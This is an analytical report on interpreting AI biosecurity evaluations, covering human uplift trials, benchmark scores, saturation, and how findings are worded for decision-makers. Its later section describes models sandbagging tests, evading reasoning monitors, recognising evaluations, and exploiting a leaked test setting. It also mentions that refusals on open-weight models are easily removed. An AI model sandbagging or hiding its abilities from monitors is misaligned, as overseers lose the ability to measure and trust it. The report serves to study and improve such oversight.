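| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
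|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core laboratory sequence (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 points | 1.25 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
| DNA design in ABC-Bench (Zhang and colleagues) | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 |
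| Long-Form Virology (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.92 |

The novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, including both of the virology and pathogen tests in the table. The experts had the internet but no AI.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall effect as "4.16× more accurate", and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats that wording. The figure is an odds ratio, and the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate. The two kinds of ratio are close when success is rare but diverge quickly as it becomes common. If the DNA-design scores in the table were chances of success, their odds ratio would be about 17, while their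 plain ratio is 4.7. Anyone who briefs a minister on a ratio should find out which kind it is.

Both studies can be right, even though one found a large effect and the other found none it could confirm. In tasks done on a computer, the model can supply the finished answer and the novice only has to pass it on. Many participants seem to have done this, since their answers often contained text written by a model. Some would have scored higher if they had changed the model's answers less. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 49.2% on its own, while novices with models averaged 25.3%. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the procedure after getting a correct answer, and someone who completes the first two tasks can still fail the third.

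The internet also helped one comparison group more than the other. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out questions that a web search can solve, so novices with only the internet were very likely to score badly. This makes the ratio larger than it would be on an ordinary set of virology questions. Active Site's internet group had videos that demonstrated the techniques, and more than half of its members grew cells.

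The last row of the table supports this explanation. In Long-Form Virology, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper that the task was based on, and the models made no clear difference. Perhaps the models mainly help people find the right information, which the paper had already given them. The evidence is weak because the team accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for this task.

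There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of the effects. The written test results come from only ten people, who answered enough questions to show how models affected their own scores but are too few to represent novices in general. Participants also knew whether they had a model, which may have changed how hard they tried. Still, a rise from 5% to 28% on a difficult virology test is hard to explain by effort alone.

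Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This figure applies to the commercial models of 2025, before several developers strengthened their filters.

### Trials of written plans

Developers often use a cheaper design, in which participants write a plan for making or acquiring a biological weapon and specialists grade it. A written plan can cover more of the route to an attack than a laboratory task, and nobody has to handle biological materials. But a plan can score well and still fail at the first attempt in a laboratory, and graders may miss the flaw that would cause the failure.

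Anthropic has run such trials for successive models. In early ones, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, novices planned how they would acquire a weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, the notable uplift in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Later trials involved people with doctorates. Anthropic reported in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that experts did 1.97 times as well on a virus-reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. In a trial reported in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, participants with AI scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for those without it. Even the best plans were not fully viable.

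The second result gives a ratio of about 1.7, which is not good evidence that the newer model helped less, because the highest possible ratio depends on the comparison group's score. If that group scores 0.37, even perfect plans can only produce a ratio of 2.7, whereas a score of 0.10 would allow a ratio of 10. Ratios for successive models form a trend only if the task, the marking and the comparison group's score stay much the same.

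Anthropic ran these trials itself, and the plans are too hazardous to publish, so readers of the system cards can check the arithmetic but can't regrade the plans or judge whether the graders were strict. An outside evaluator could do both if Anthropic gave it the plans and the grading sheets.

Reflection AI reported a smaller trial in November 2026. The company wanted to know whether Beam, its open-weight model, would help a novice more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available. It recruited people with no scientific education and gave ten of them Beam and ten Kimi K3, without telling them which model they had. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. The consultancy Nemesys Insights designed the marking scheme with two outside specialists, and an expert marked the plans.

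The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. One person produced most of that gap by scoring 56 with Kimi K3, about 85% of the group's total. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam, so the median was zero in both groups.

Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that the group averages depend heavily on individuals, but concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support this conclusion, because uplift is a comparison with what people can do without AI, and no group worked without it. Ten people are also too few to rule out an uncommon success. If a quarter of all novices could write a strong plan with Beam, there would still be about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) that none of ten randomly chosen novices could.

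The lower scores with Beam may also reflect refusals. On BioTIER, the released version of Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk prompts, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. If refusals explain part of the gap, the gap is not very reassuring, because users can remove an open-weight model's refusals.

### Skilled users

Most of the evidence about novices comes from a few studies, and there is even less evidence about people who already know some biology. This second gap matters most for the upper thresholds, OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2, which mainly concern skilled users.

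OpenAI ran the earliest large trial with experts in January 2024, testing GPT-4 with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students. Each participant wrote answers to tasks about creating a biological threat. Access to the model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Like Anthropic's later trials with people who held doctorates, this one involved no laboratory work.

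Published laboratory trials have mostly tested novices. Apart from their own trial, Hong and colleagues found only a few hands-on studies, all of which were short or had ten or fewer participants. They suggest that trained scientists may gain more from a model than novices do, because scientists know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. If so, the small effect in their trial does not show what a skilled user could achieve. Experts might instead gain less, since they already know much of what a model could tell them, and only a trial with experts could settle the question.

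Trials with experts are hard to arrange because experts are scarce and expensive, and tasks that challenge them take longer than tasks that challenge students. Officials worry most about the ability to create something new, but it is difficult to find a harmless task that tests this ability and has a result graders can recognise as correct.

In a project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 suggest improvements to a routine laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments. Experiments of this kind can show that a model's ideas work in practice, but they can't show how much better scientists do with the model because they include no comparison with scientists who work without it.

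### Old models, stand-in tasks and cost

A trial of this kind is out of date by the time it is published. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. For most of the trial, participants had o3 and other models from spring 2025, because GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Models have since become much better at answering virology questions. Published evidence from physical laboratories still seems to cover no models newer than those of 2025. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of wet-laboratory trials for more capable models but has not reported any results.

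Defenders of the trials can reply that people change more slowly than models. The Active Site records show where novices got stuck, and evaluators can check whether a newer model would have given the right advice at those points. This check takes days instead of months and can show that an old obstacle is gone, but not whether novices would then finish or get stuck later.

Critics also object that stand-in tasks are unrealistic, which could make them easier or harder than a real attempt. Active Site made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and by splitting the process into separate tasks. It also made the work harder by imposing limits that a determined group would not face. People could work only four hours a day, could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and had to stop after eight weeks. Since nobody knows which differences matter more, the success rates of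 about 5% and 7% should not be read as a real novice's chance of success. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, because both worked under the same conditions.

Large trials are rare mainly because they are expensive. Active Site paid its 153 participants by the hour, and they attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. A repeat with 350 people per group would need over 100,000 hours.

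Researchers could detect an effect with fewer participants by choosing tasks that more people complete. If 30% of the comparison group succeeded, a trial would need about 40 people per group to detect a doubling of the success rate, compared with 350 when 6% succeed. However, easier tasks are less like the difficult work that worries officials. Hong and colleagues also recommend recording progress through each step. This reveals differences that a pass-or-fail result would miss, though novices who get further with a model may still not complete the task.

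Trials are harder to shorten than to make cheaper. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days after SecureBio first got access to it, while the laboratory work alone in Active Site's trial took eight weeks. Unless developers delay releases or start trials on early checkpoints, they will have to make decisions about each new model based on evidence about how people used an older one.

More realistic trials face tighter ethical limits, because participants learn more of what an attacker needs to know and the trial produces documents that someone has to keep secret. An ethics board approved Active Site's protocol, and Active Site asked specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security whether publication was safe. Nemesys Insights left several key points out of its marking scheme in case the scheme became useful to an attacker. The omission was sensible, but it means that a plan could have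 earned full marks in Reflection AI's trial without including everything it needed to work.

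## From a test score to a claim about risk

Trials with people are slow and cover few models, so an executive or official deciding about a new model mostly has test scores to go on. Mueller and Donoughe distinguish between whether a model knows biology and whether it meaningfully expands people's ability to cause harm. A high score is evidence of knowledge. To conclude from it that a model raises the risk of an attack, someone has to accept five premises:

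1. The model scores above experts.
2. The test questions represent a real skill.
3. A lack of that skill holds attackers back.
4. A real user could obtain the skill from the model as released.
5. The attacker could get through the remaining steps.

If an official considers each of the five premises 80% likely, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. She can therefore find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion. The probability that the model is dangerous could be higher than 33%, because the model might also raise the risk in a way this argument leaves out.

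Two reviews deal with this gap between scores and risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) draws on hundreds of papers and is mostly about how far biosecurity evaluations are from estimating real-world risk. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, examined the published evaluations of eight developers. It concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that the possibility was too plausible to dismiss.

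### The five premises

The easiest premise to defend is that leading models outscore experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 31% as its indicative threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. That is roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile scored. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%, with no credit for refusals.

The best objection is that the same model doesn't beat experts on every troubleshooting test. On open-ended questions about errors planted in published laboratory procedures, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36%, well below the 80th percentile of 19 scientists with doctorates (54%). Counting every refusal as correct raised its score only to 45.37%. Yet on a test built from unpublished procedures, it scored 48.44%, compared with 36.4% for experts at the 80th percentile. It is true that an attacker only needs help where he is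 stuck, but an official then has to know which test corresponds to that point.

Tests also differ in how well their questions represent a real skill. Ho and Berg compared three widely used ones. They thought WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, was closer to a science quiz than to real work. LAB-Bench, a test of general research skills, includes questions on published procedures with artificial errors, but an attacker could look up the correct version. They considered VCT much more informative because it targets practical know-how. Even so, they argued that benchmarks almost always leave out much of the complexity of real work, and that experts disagree about how much this matters.

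Developers have responded by writing more realistic questions. For the test based on unpublished procedures, OpenAI asked scientists to write down methods they had used themselves, introduce realistic mistakes and describe the failed result. But the model still gets a clear account of the failure from someone with a doctorate, whereas a novice may not notice the detail that matters, let alone describe it.

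The next premise is that a lack of this skill holds attackers back. OpenAI's hypothesis is that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices. It has also acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about the route to a weapon. Sceptics object that the knowledge that matters is manual skill, which people acquire only by doing the work and no written test can measure. Ho and Berg reply that virologists don't seem to regard a lack of manual skill as clearly more important than other obstacles, and that some tacit knowledge can be put into words. Both sides are talking about novices. Experts can already troubleshoot, so a high VCT score is poor evidence that a model would help them.

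The argument assumes that a real user could obtain the skill, but safeguards may prevent this. SecureBio measured GPT-6 Astra's capabilities with the production classifiers off, so the scores describe help that an ordinary user may not get. When Turner used a group of AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he eventually did the checking by hand.

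The strongest reply is that a determined user who is refused by one company's model can get help from an open-weight model instead. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing the safeguards on open-weight models was trivial and cheap, and that these models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of the leading models. But the same finding weakens the case against any particular new release, because a user who can already get similar help elsewhere gains less from it.

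Guerra's view that information is one small step on a long pathway is an objection to the last premise. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, facing technical, operational and motivational barriers along the way. Ho and Berg add that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting notice. They also give the counterargument that quite a lot of people already have access to such laboratories, and that an attacker may not need one.

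This reply creates a difficulty because all five premises have to hold for the same person, which is easy to miss when judging each one separately. A novice with no laboratory may lack the skill but is unlikely to complete the remaining steps, while a virologist with a laboratory could complete more of them but already has the skill. The argument works best for someone in between, such as a biologist who has access to equipment but has never worked with viruses. An official who hears that a model "raises the risk" should ask who the attacker is assumed to be.

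Even if all five premises hold, someone must decide whether the increase in risk is large enough to matter. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasts biology with cybersecurity, where a model can find a flaw and exploit it directly. Causing harm with biology takes physical work, so SecureBio expects danger to grow gradually with uplift, with no single clear threshold. Deciding where to set a threshold is partly a policy choice.

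### Ruling out and ruling in

Ho and Berg argue that a poor score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a good score is highly ambiguous. Similarly, someone who can't name the parts of a boat is very unlikely to be able to sail round the world, but plenty of people who can name them can't sail.

Evaluators call evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability a rule-out, and evidence that it has one a rule-in. Some invented numbers show how different the two can be. Suppose that, before testing, an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would materially help an attacker. Suppose also that 95% of dangerous models would get a high score, but so would 70% of the others, because knowing a lot of biology is common and mostly harmless. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

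| Result | Dangerous models | Other models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 190 | 560 | 190 ÷ 750 = 25% |
| Low score | 10 | 240 | 10 ÷ 250 = 4% |

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before it is tested. A high score might raise that only to about 25%, while a low score might cut it to 4%. Nobody knows the real percentages, but a low score is stronger evidence than a high one whenever nearly all dangerous models score high and many harmless ones do too.

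Developers' decisions reflect this asymmetry. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025, it said it could no longer clearly rule out the risk, as it had for earlier models, but did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous. Ho and Berg thought the decision largely justified. OpenAI likewise treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and says that further laboratory trials may change that conclusion. A minister who hears that a model has "reached" a threshold should find out whether the developer has evidence that the model is dangerous or only can no longer rule it out.

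Several high scores are stronger evidence than one, but usually by less than people expect. With the percentages above, three high scores on fully independent tests would raise the probability to about 38%. A low score on a fourth would then lower it to 9%, below its starting value. GPT-6 Astra had this mix of results on OpenAI's four tests for High, passing the indicative thresholds on three and missing the one on published procedures.

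This means that "three out of four" is a poor summary of the evidence, because one failure on a good rule-out test can outweigh several passes. It doesn't follow that OpenAI should have rated the model lower, because the four tests overlap, their real percentages are unknown, and the company also relied on outside testing, expert questioning and earlier laboratory trials.

Passing a task is strong evidence that a model is dangerous only if harmless models rarely pass it. If 60% of dangerous models passed and only 5% of the others did, a pass would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 75%. A failure would still leave it at about 10%, so the same task would be worse at ruling danger out. Laboratory trials come closer to this kind of evidence than written questions do, but developers mostly report the latter. In the system cards that Ho and Berg studied, automatically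 marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

A rule-in also needs a threshold that a result could reach. In Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, the comparison group averaged 25%, and Anthropic set one threshold for significant additional risk at five times that group's performance. Ho and Berg pointed out that this seemed to require a score of 125%. The threshold would make sense if the scale went above 100%, but Anthropic had not published the scale's range.

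### Saturation

A test is saturated when top models score so high that evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart or rule anything out. In the example above, if models improve until 99% of dangerous models and 99% of the others get a high score, 198 of the 990 high scorers are dangerous. That is 20%, the same as the probability before the test. A low score would be just as uninformative, and an evaluator should first suspect a software fault or a refusal.

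A test can still rank models well after it has lost the ability to rule out danger. Anthropic described VCT as saturated in the Claude Opus 4 system card because models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8%. They were right that there was plenty of room for improvement, and scores have since risen to about 61%. But VCT could already no longer show that the leading models were less capable than experts.

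OpenAI has the same problem with its tests for High. It believes its test on unpublished procedures may be approaching saturation and the knowledge test it developed with Gryphon Scientific may already be saturated, and it is considering retiring both.

An overall score can also hide a large improvement when a test is nearly saturated. For example, a test might have 70 easy questions that every recent model gets right and 30 hard ones. If a new model gets 15 of the hard questions right and its predecessor got 6, the total rises only from 76% to 85%, even though the number of correct answers to hard questions has more than doubled.

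In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed benchmark results using item response theory. This method from exam design estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many benchmark tasks were no longer informative, but some difficult ones still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. The benchmarks are therefore still worth examining, even when they are described as saturated.

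OpenAI has moved to harder tests for its Critical threshold, which concerns novel threats. It kept one existing test and added three based on unpublished experimental data. In all four, the model has to predict laboratory results. The table gives the best result from any version of GPT-6 Astra.

| Subject of the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering of viral carriers for genes | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
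| Protein function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Interaction of viruses and hosts | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | not given | 12.58 | 9.40 |

A low score on these tests can still be evidence of limited design ability. OpenAI argues that predicting the effects of changes to a known protein is a more constrained problem than designing something new, so a model that does badly at prediction probably has limited ability at design. This is reasonable, but it depends on thresholds that OpenAI calls preliminary. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If the thresholds are too high, a dangerous model could score below all of them. A low score also doesn't rule out help with routes to harm that the tests don't represent, so OpenAI plans to cover more routes.

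### Common misreadings

#### Mistaking a high rank for practical skill

When SecureBio published VCT in April 2025, the most quotable result was that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists. The announcement *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* specified that o3 outperformed them "when compared directly on question subsets within the experts' specialties". According to OpenAI, 36 virologists took the test, so 94% is about 34 people.

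The claim is true and important, but it is about answering questions. The 34 virologists can also grow cells, notice when a culture looks wrong and repeat an experiment until it works. Saying that a model "can do virology" would imply that it has those abilities too, which VCT doesn't test.

The online tracker TakeoverBench lists models by their VCT scores under the title *Biological weapons development*, with Claude Opus 4.5 at the top on 48%. VCT is a sensible choice because several developers use it, so their models can be compared. The score means that the model correctly answered 48% of a set of troubleshooting questions, from which SecureBio had left out the most hazardous material. But a visitor who sees 48% under that title could easily conclude that the model is halfway to being able to make a weapon.

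#### Mistaking a null trial for safety

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) discusses Active Site's laboratory trial together with a second trial from the same month, and describes both as rigorous studies with nuanced results. An official could still take the lack of a significant difference in Active Site's trial as proof that the models were safe.

A non-significant result like this should change the official's mind only a little. If models doubled the odds of success, the trial still had about a 64% chance of a non-significant result, because so few novices succeeded. If models made no difference, that chance was about 95%. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40% (0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95)).

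Readers can make the same mistake with literature reviews. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) found that the available studies did not suggest an immediate risk from current models. It also described the research as nascent and often speculative, so this finding partly reflects how little good evidence there was. The models it called current are now about two years old.

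A reader can also mistake a study's question for its answer. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes Zhang and colleagues as saying it "remains unclear" whether language models help novices. That sentence opens the summary of their paper and explains why they ran the study. They found that models helped novices a great deal on most of the study's computer-based tasks.

#### Comparing scores from different settings

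The GPT-6 Astra system card originally gave the model's score on World Class Bio (WCB), SecureBio's test of very rare knowledge, as 61.6%. OpenAI corrected this to 59.2% on 30 October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). SecureBio had run GPT-6 Astra with web search, while the comparison models had run without it. The correction widened GPT-6 Astra's deficit against GPT-5.6 Sol from 6.0 points to 8.4. The system card had been public since 3 September, so anyone who copied the score before the correction may still be using the wrong one.

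The other case has no clear explanation. SecureBio measured 53.2% for GPT-5.5 before its release, but its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol implies that the same model scored about 59%. A reader who compared the earlier figure with the 68% that SecureBio reported for GPT-5.6 Sol would think the newer model scored about 15 percentage points higher, instead of about nine.

Refusals can't explain the whole gap between 53.2% and 59%. The April version refused 4.9% of the questions, and answering all of them correctly would have raised its score only to about 55.5%. Web search might have contributed, but it raised GPT-6 Astra's score by only 2.4 points. Until the cause is known, only the nine-point comparison is safe to quote, because SecureBio made it itself.

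Even a single document can contain several scores for the same model on the same test. The GPT-6 Astra system card gives three for VCT. OpenAI measured 55.78%, or 63.11% with every refusal counted as correct, and SecureBio measured 57.8% after excluding refusals. A briefing that used the highest figure for a new model and the lowest for an old one would report an improvement even if there had been none.

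Counting refusals as correct can also make a more cautious model look more capable. On the Gryphon test, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.0% by this method, five points above GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights but refuses less often. OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Astra's large score gains over earlier models come mostly from its safety training.

#### Treating an index as a measure of danger

SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several benchmarks into a single score. The benchmarks cover abilities such as laboratory troubleshooting and writing code for laboratory machines. SecureBio uses the index to show how quickly models are improving. This is a good use for it because a trend across many tests is less sensitive to the quirks of any one test.

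The index is less suitable for judging how dangerous a particular model is, partly because refusals lower it. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers added safeguards. A fall in the index could therefore mean a model knows less or refuses more. The difference matters a great deal for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals.

Combining scores also hides how the abilities fit together. Suppose an attacker needs help with three stages. One model gives him a 90% chance of passing each of the first two but no chance of passing the third, while another gives him a 60% chance at every stage. A simple average would give both models 60%, but his chance of passing all three stages is zero with the first model and about 22% (0.6³) with the second. SecureBio's index may weight its parts differently, but any single number leaves out some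 of this information.

A commenter on SecureBio's post asked how anyone could prove that a model with a higher index score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, and not just better at structured tests. The most direct way would be to run laboratory trials of models with different scores. The published trials seem to cover only models from 2025, so for now the index shows that capabilities are rising but not how much danger each extra point adds.

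### When the score itself is unreliable

All these misreadings start from a correct score. A score can also be wrong because the answers leaked, because the evaluator failed to elicit the model's best performance, or because the model behaved differently on the test than in ordinary use.

#### Leaked answers

Leaks usually happen when test questions end up in a model's training data, but a model can also pick up hints about the answers during the test. In one of OpenAI's older tests for Critical, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell it that exactly one would, but some intermediate versions of its models inferred this from a setting on the test computer whose name contained "single_true". With that information, a model can score 20% by guessing, against a threshold of 30%.

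OpenAI retired the test after finding the leak and other limitations. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%, so the leak didn't inflate its score. That result is strange, since choosing one protein at random would succeed a fifth of the time. The model may have rejected all the candidates or chosen several, in which case the score reflects how it approached the question as much as what it knows about proteins.

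OpenAI found a clearer case of remembered answers in cybersecurity. During one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the software flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead. OpenAI acknowledged that knowledge of published flaws may have inflated the model's results on that benchmark.

The usual defence is to test models on unpublished results. According to Turner, OpenAI collected 21 such results from seven academics for an exploratory test called Bio-Probe, and asked the model to predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. Unpublished results can't have reached the model through the scientific literature, but they are hard to collect in large numbers. With only 21, one or two lucky guesses can noticeably change the score.

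#### Weak elicitation

Unlike leaks, which make scores too high, weak elicitation makes them too low. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better prompts, further training, more time or different software might draw out more ability than its staff or outside testers saw. SecureBio noticed that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes lost marks through simple mistakes that a user could quickly fix, such as wrong indentation in a program.

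Weak elicitation matters most when a low score is used to rule out risk, because that conclusion depends on dangerous models rarely getting a low score. An executive who wants to rely on a low score should therefore ask how hard the evaluator tried to raise it. This matters less after a high score, because more effort could only have raised the score further.

#### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test might behave more cautiously than usual, or it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make its score a poor guide to what users will get from it.

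OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, without being detected by the company's monitors, which read the model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors, so they show that it can hide its ability but not that it does so on its own initiative. Even so, an evaluator can no longer assume that a monitor would notice sandbagging.

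A low score would be much less reassuring if some dangerous models deliberately hid their ability. In the earlier example, 95% of dangerous models scored high. If one in five of those models deliberately did badly instead, the share would fall to 76%. Of the 1,000 models, 48 dangerous ones and 240 others would then score low, so a low-scoring model would have about a 17% chance of being dangerous, instead of 4%.

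Models may also pick up the habits needed to recognise a test because those habits help prevent misuse. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 examines a task's contents and its testing environment before deciding whether to help. It often notices when the stated purpose doesn't match the files it has been given, and then refuses. This is useful against someone who disguises a harmful project as harmless research. But evaluators also use artificial settings and stand-in tasks, so a model that is good at spotting these mismatches may behave differently in a test than it would with a real user.

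The most recent evidence concerns GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He notes that its results fell slightly on the tests for High and improved a little overall on those for Critical. He worries about sandbagging, though he says this comes more from his general concern about it than from the scores. The slight fall could also come from more refusals or from ordinary variation between runs.

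SecureBio's results offer a rough check on whether GPT-6.2 Astra hid dangerous abilities during testing. A model doing so would most likely underperform on dangerous subjects but not on harmless ones. GPT-6.2 Astra instead scored higher than GPT-6 Astra in virology and dangerous pathogens, and lower in ordinary molecular biology. These scores give no sign that it held back on the subjects that worry evaluators most, but the differences are small, and a model might hide its abilities only on the longer tasks that look most like a real attack.

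## Putting findings into words that support a decision

Even a reliable score can be misstated when it is passed on to people who will never see the test. A claim about a test easily becomes a claim about an attack, often without anyone noticing the change.

### Four kinds of statement

A surveyor inspecting a dance hall can report that one beam has a crack four centimetres deep. With some engineering calculations, she can add that the floor will hold 80 people but probably not 150. To say whether the floor is likely to collapse this year, she also needs to know how many people come on Saturdays. Whether to close the hall depends on how much danger the owner will accept and what closing would cost.

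Biological evaluations produce the same four kinds of statement.

| Statement | Example | What the speaker needs to know | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | With its filters off, the model answered 61% of the questions correctly | How the test went | Whoever ran the test |
| Judgement of capability | The model solves written virology problems better than most virologists | Whether the questions represent the skill | An evaluator with specialists in the subject |
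| Judgement of risk | The model makes an attack by a novice more likely | Who might attack, what they lack and how well the safeguards work | Evaluator, developer and security agencies together |
| Recommendation | Offer the model only to vetted laboratories | How much risk is acceptable and what the restriction would cost | Anyone can propose it, but someone with authority must decide |

An outside evaluator has the knowledge needed for the first two. For the third, she usually lacks security agencies' secret information about attackers and the developer's details of customers and safeguards. She can still make recommendations based on what she knows, such as running another test or fixing a faulty refusal.

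An evaluator should state her judgement of capability and list what else someone would need to know to judge the risk. If she reports only results, as some people would prefer, an executive who can't interpret a score will get the interpretation from the developer's staff, who have a product to release. It also helps to show who made each finding. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card has separate sections for the biological evaluations by SecureBio and CAISI, a US government institute.

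A company's threshold classification is harder to categorise because it combines a judgement of capability with a decision about safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI was "treating" three models as High in biology, but that none of them "reach" High in AI self-improvement. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI wrote that the biological evaluations "met our threshold for High capability". "Treating" describes what the company decided to do, while "met" describes how the results compared with the threshold. The difference in verbs doesn't show that one model is more dangerous than another.

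### Four phrases and how people hear them

"Cannot rule out" means that an evaluator tried to show that a model was safe and could not. To use the phrase properly, she needs a test that nearly all dangerous models would pass, a score below which she would have called the model safe, and a result above that score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a score below 60% is strong evidence against a dangerous capability, while a higher score is only minor evidence for it and calls for more testing. Without such a threshold, the phrase applies to almost any model, including one that nobody has tested.

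People hear "can't rule out" in opposite ways. A doctor who can't rule out a fracture may only want an X-ray, but a finance minister who can't rule out a tax rise is often preparing to announce one. An official could therefore hear either a remote possibility or a near-admission, and the phrase fits a probability of 2% or 90%. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic described its ability to rule out the upper threshold, CB-2, as "less clear" for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Readers could tell from this that the reassurance had weakened, but not by how much.

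A developer needs less evidence to say a model is "treated as High as a precaution" than to say it "reached High". The developer only needs reason to think that leaving out necessary safeguards would be worse than adding unnecessary ones. Some listeners will take the first phrase as an admission of danger, and others as a legal formality.

A precaution can also outlast the reasons for it. Anthropic provisionally classified Claude Opus 4 as over its lower threshold, CB-1, and kept that classification for later models. In April 2026 it wrote that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". An official who sees the same label on five models in a row can't tell whether the evidence has become stronger. The developer should say what finding would turn the precaution into a firm judgement and what finding would end it.

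Because "modest uplift" sounds like a measurement, a briefing should call it an expert opinion if nobody has compared people working with and without the model. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's biological uplift was described as "modest", a word that doesn't specify how large the uplift is or what it is measured against. A security official might take it to mean a few more competent attackers in the world, while an executive might take it to mean a negligible change.

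Evaluators can avoid this by defining the word before the study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) did so for "material uplift" in a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights. Non-experts wrote attack plans, and specialists graded them without knowing who had used the model. Uplift counts as material if at least one measure improves by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of its full range. The improvement must appear both when people write a plan with the model from the start and when they use it to improve an existing plan.

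Anyone with the grades could apply this rule and get the same answer, but it can miss changes that matter. If graders put a plan's chance of success at 3% without the model and 9% with it, the chance has tripled, but a gain of six points on a 100-point scale is too small to count as material. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, the gain was 27% of the range and would easily pass the size requirement. Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology, and anyone who repeats that finding should include the definition of "material".

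An evaluator who reports "no step change" is comparing a model with its predecessor. To support this claim, the evaluator needs results for both models on the same tests, under the same settings, and the tests must be hard enough to show an improvement. A listener may take the phrase to mean "no danger", but the predecessor may already have been dangerous.

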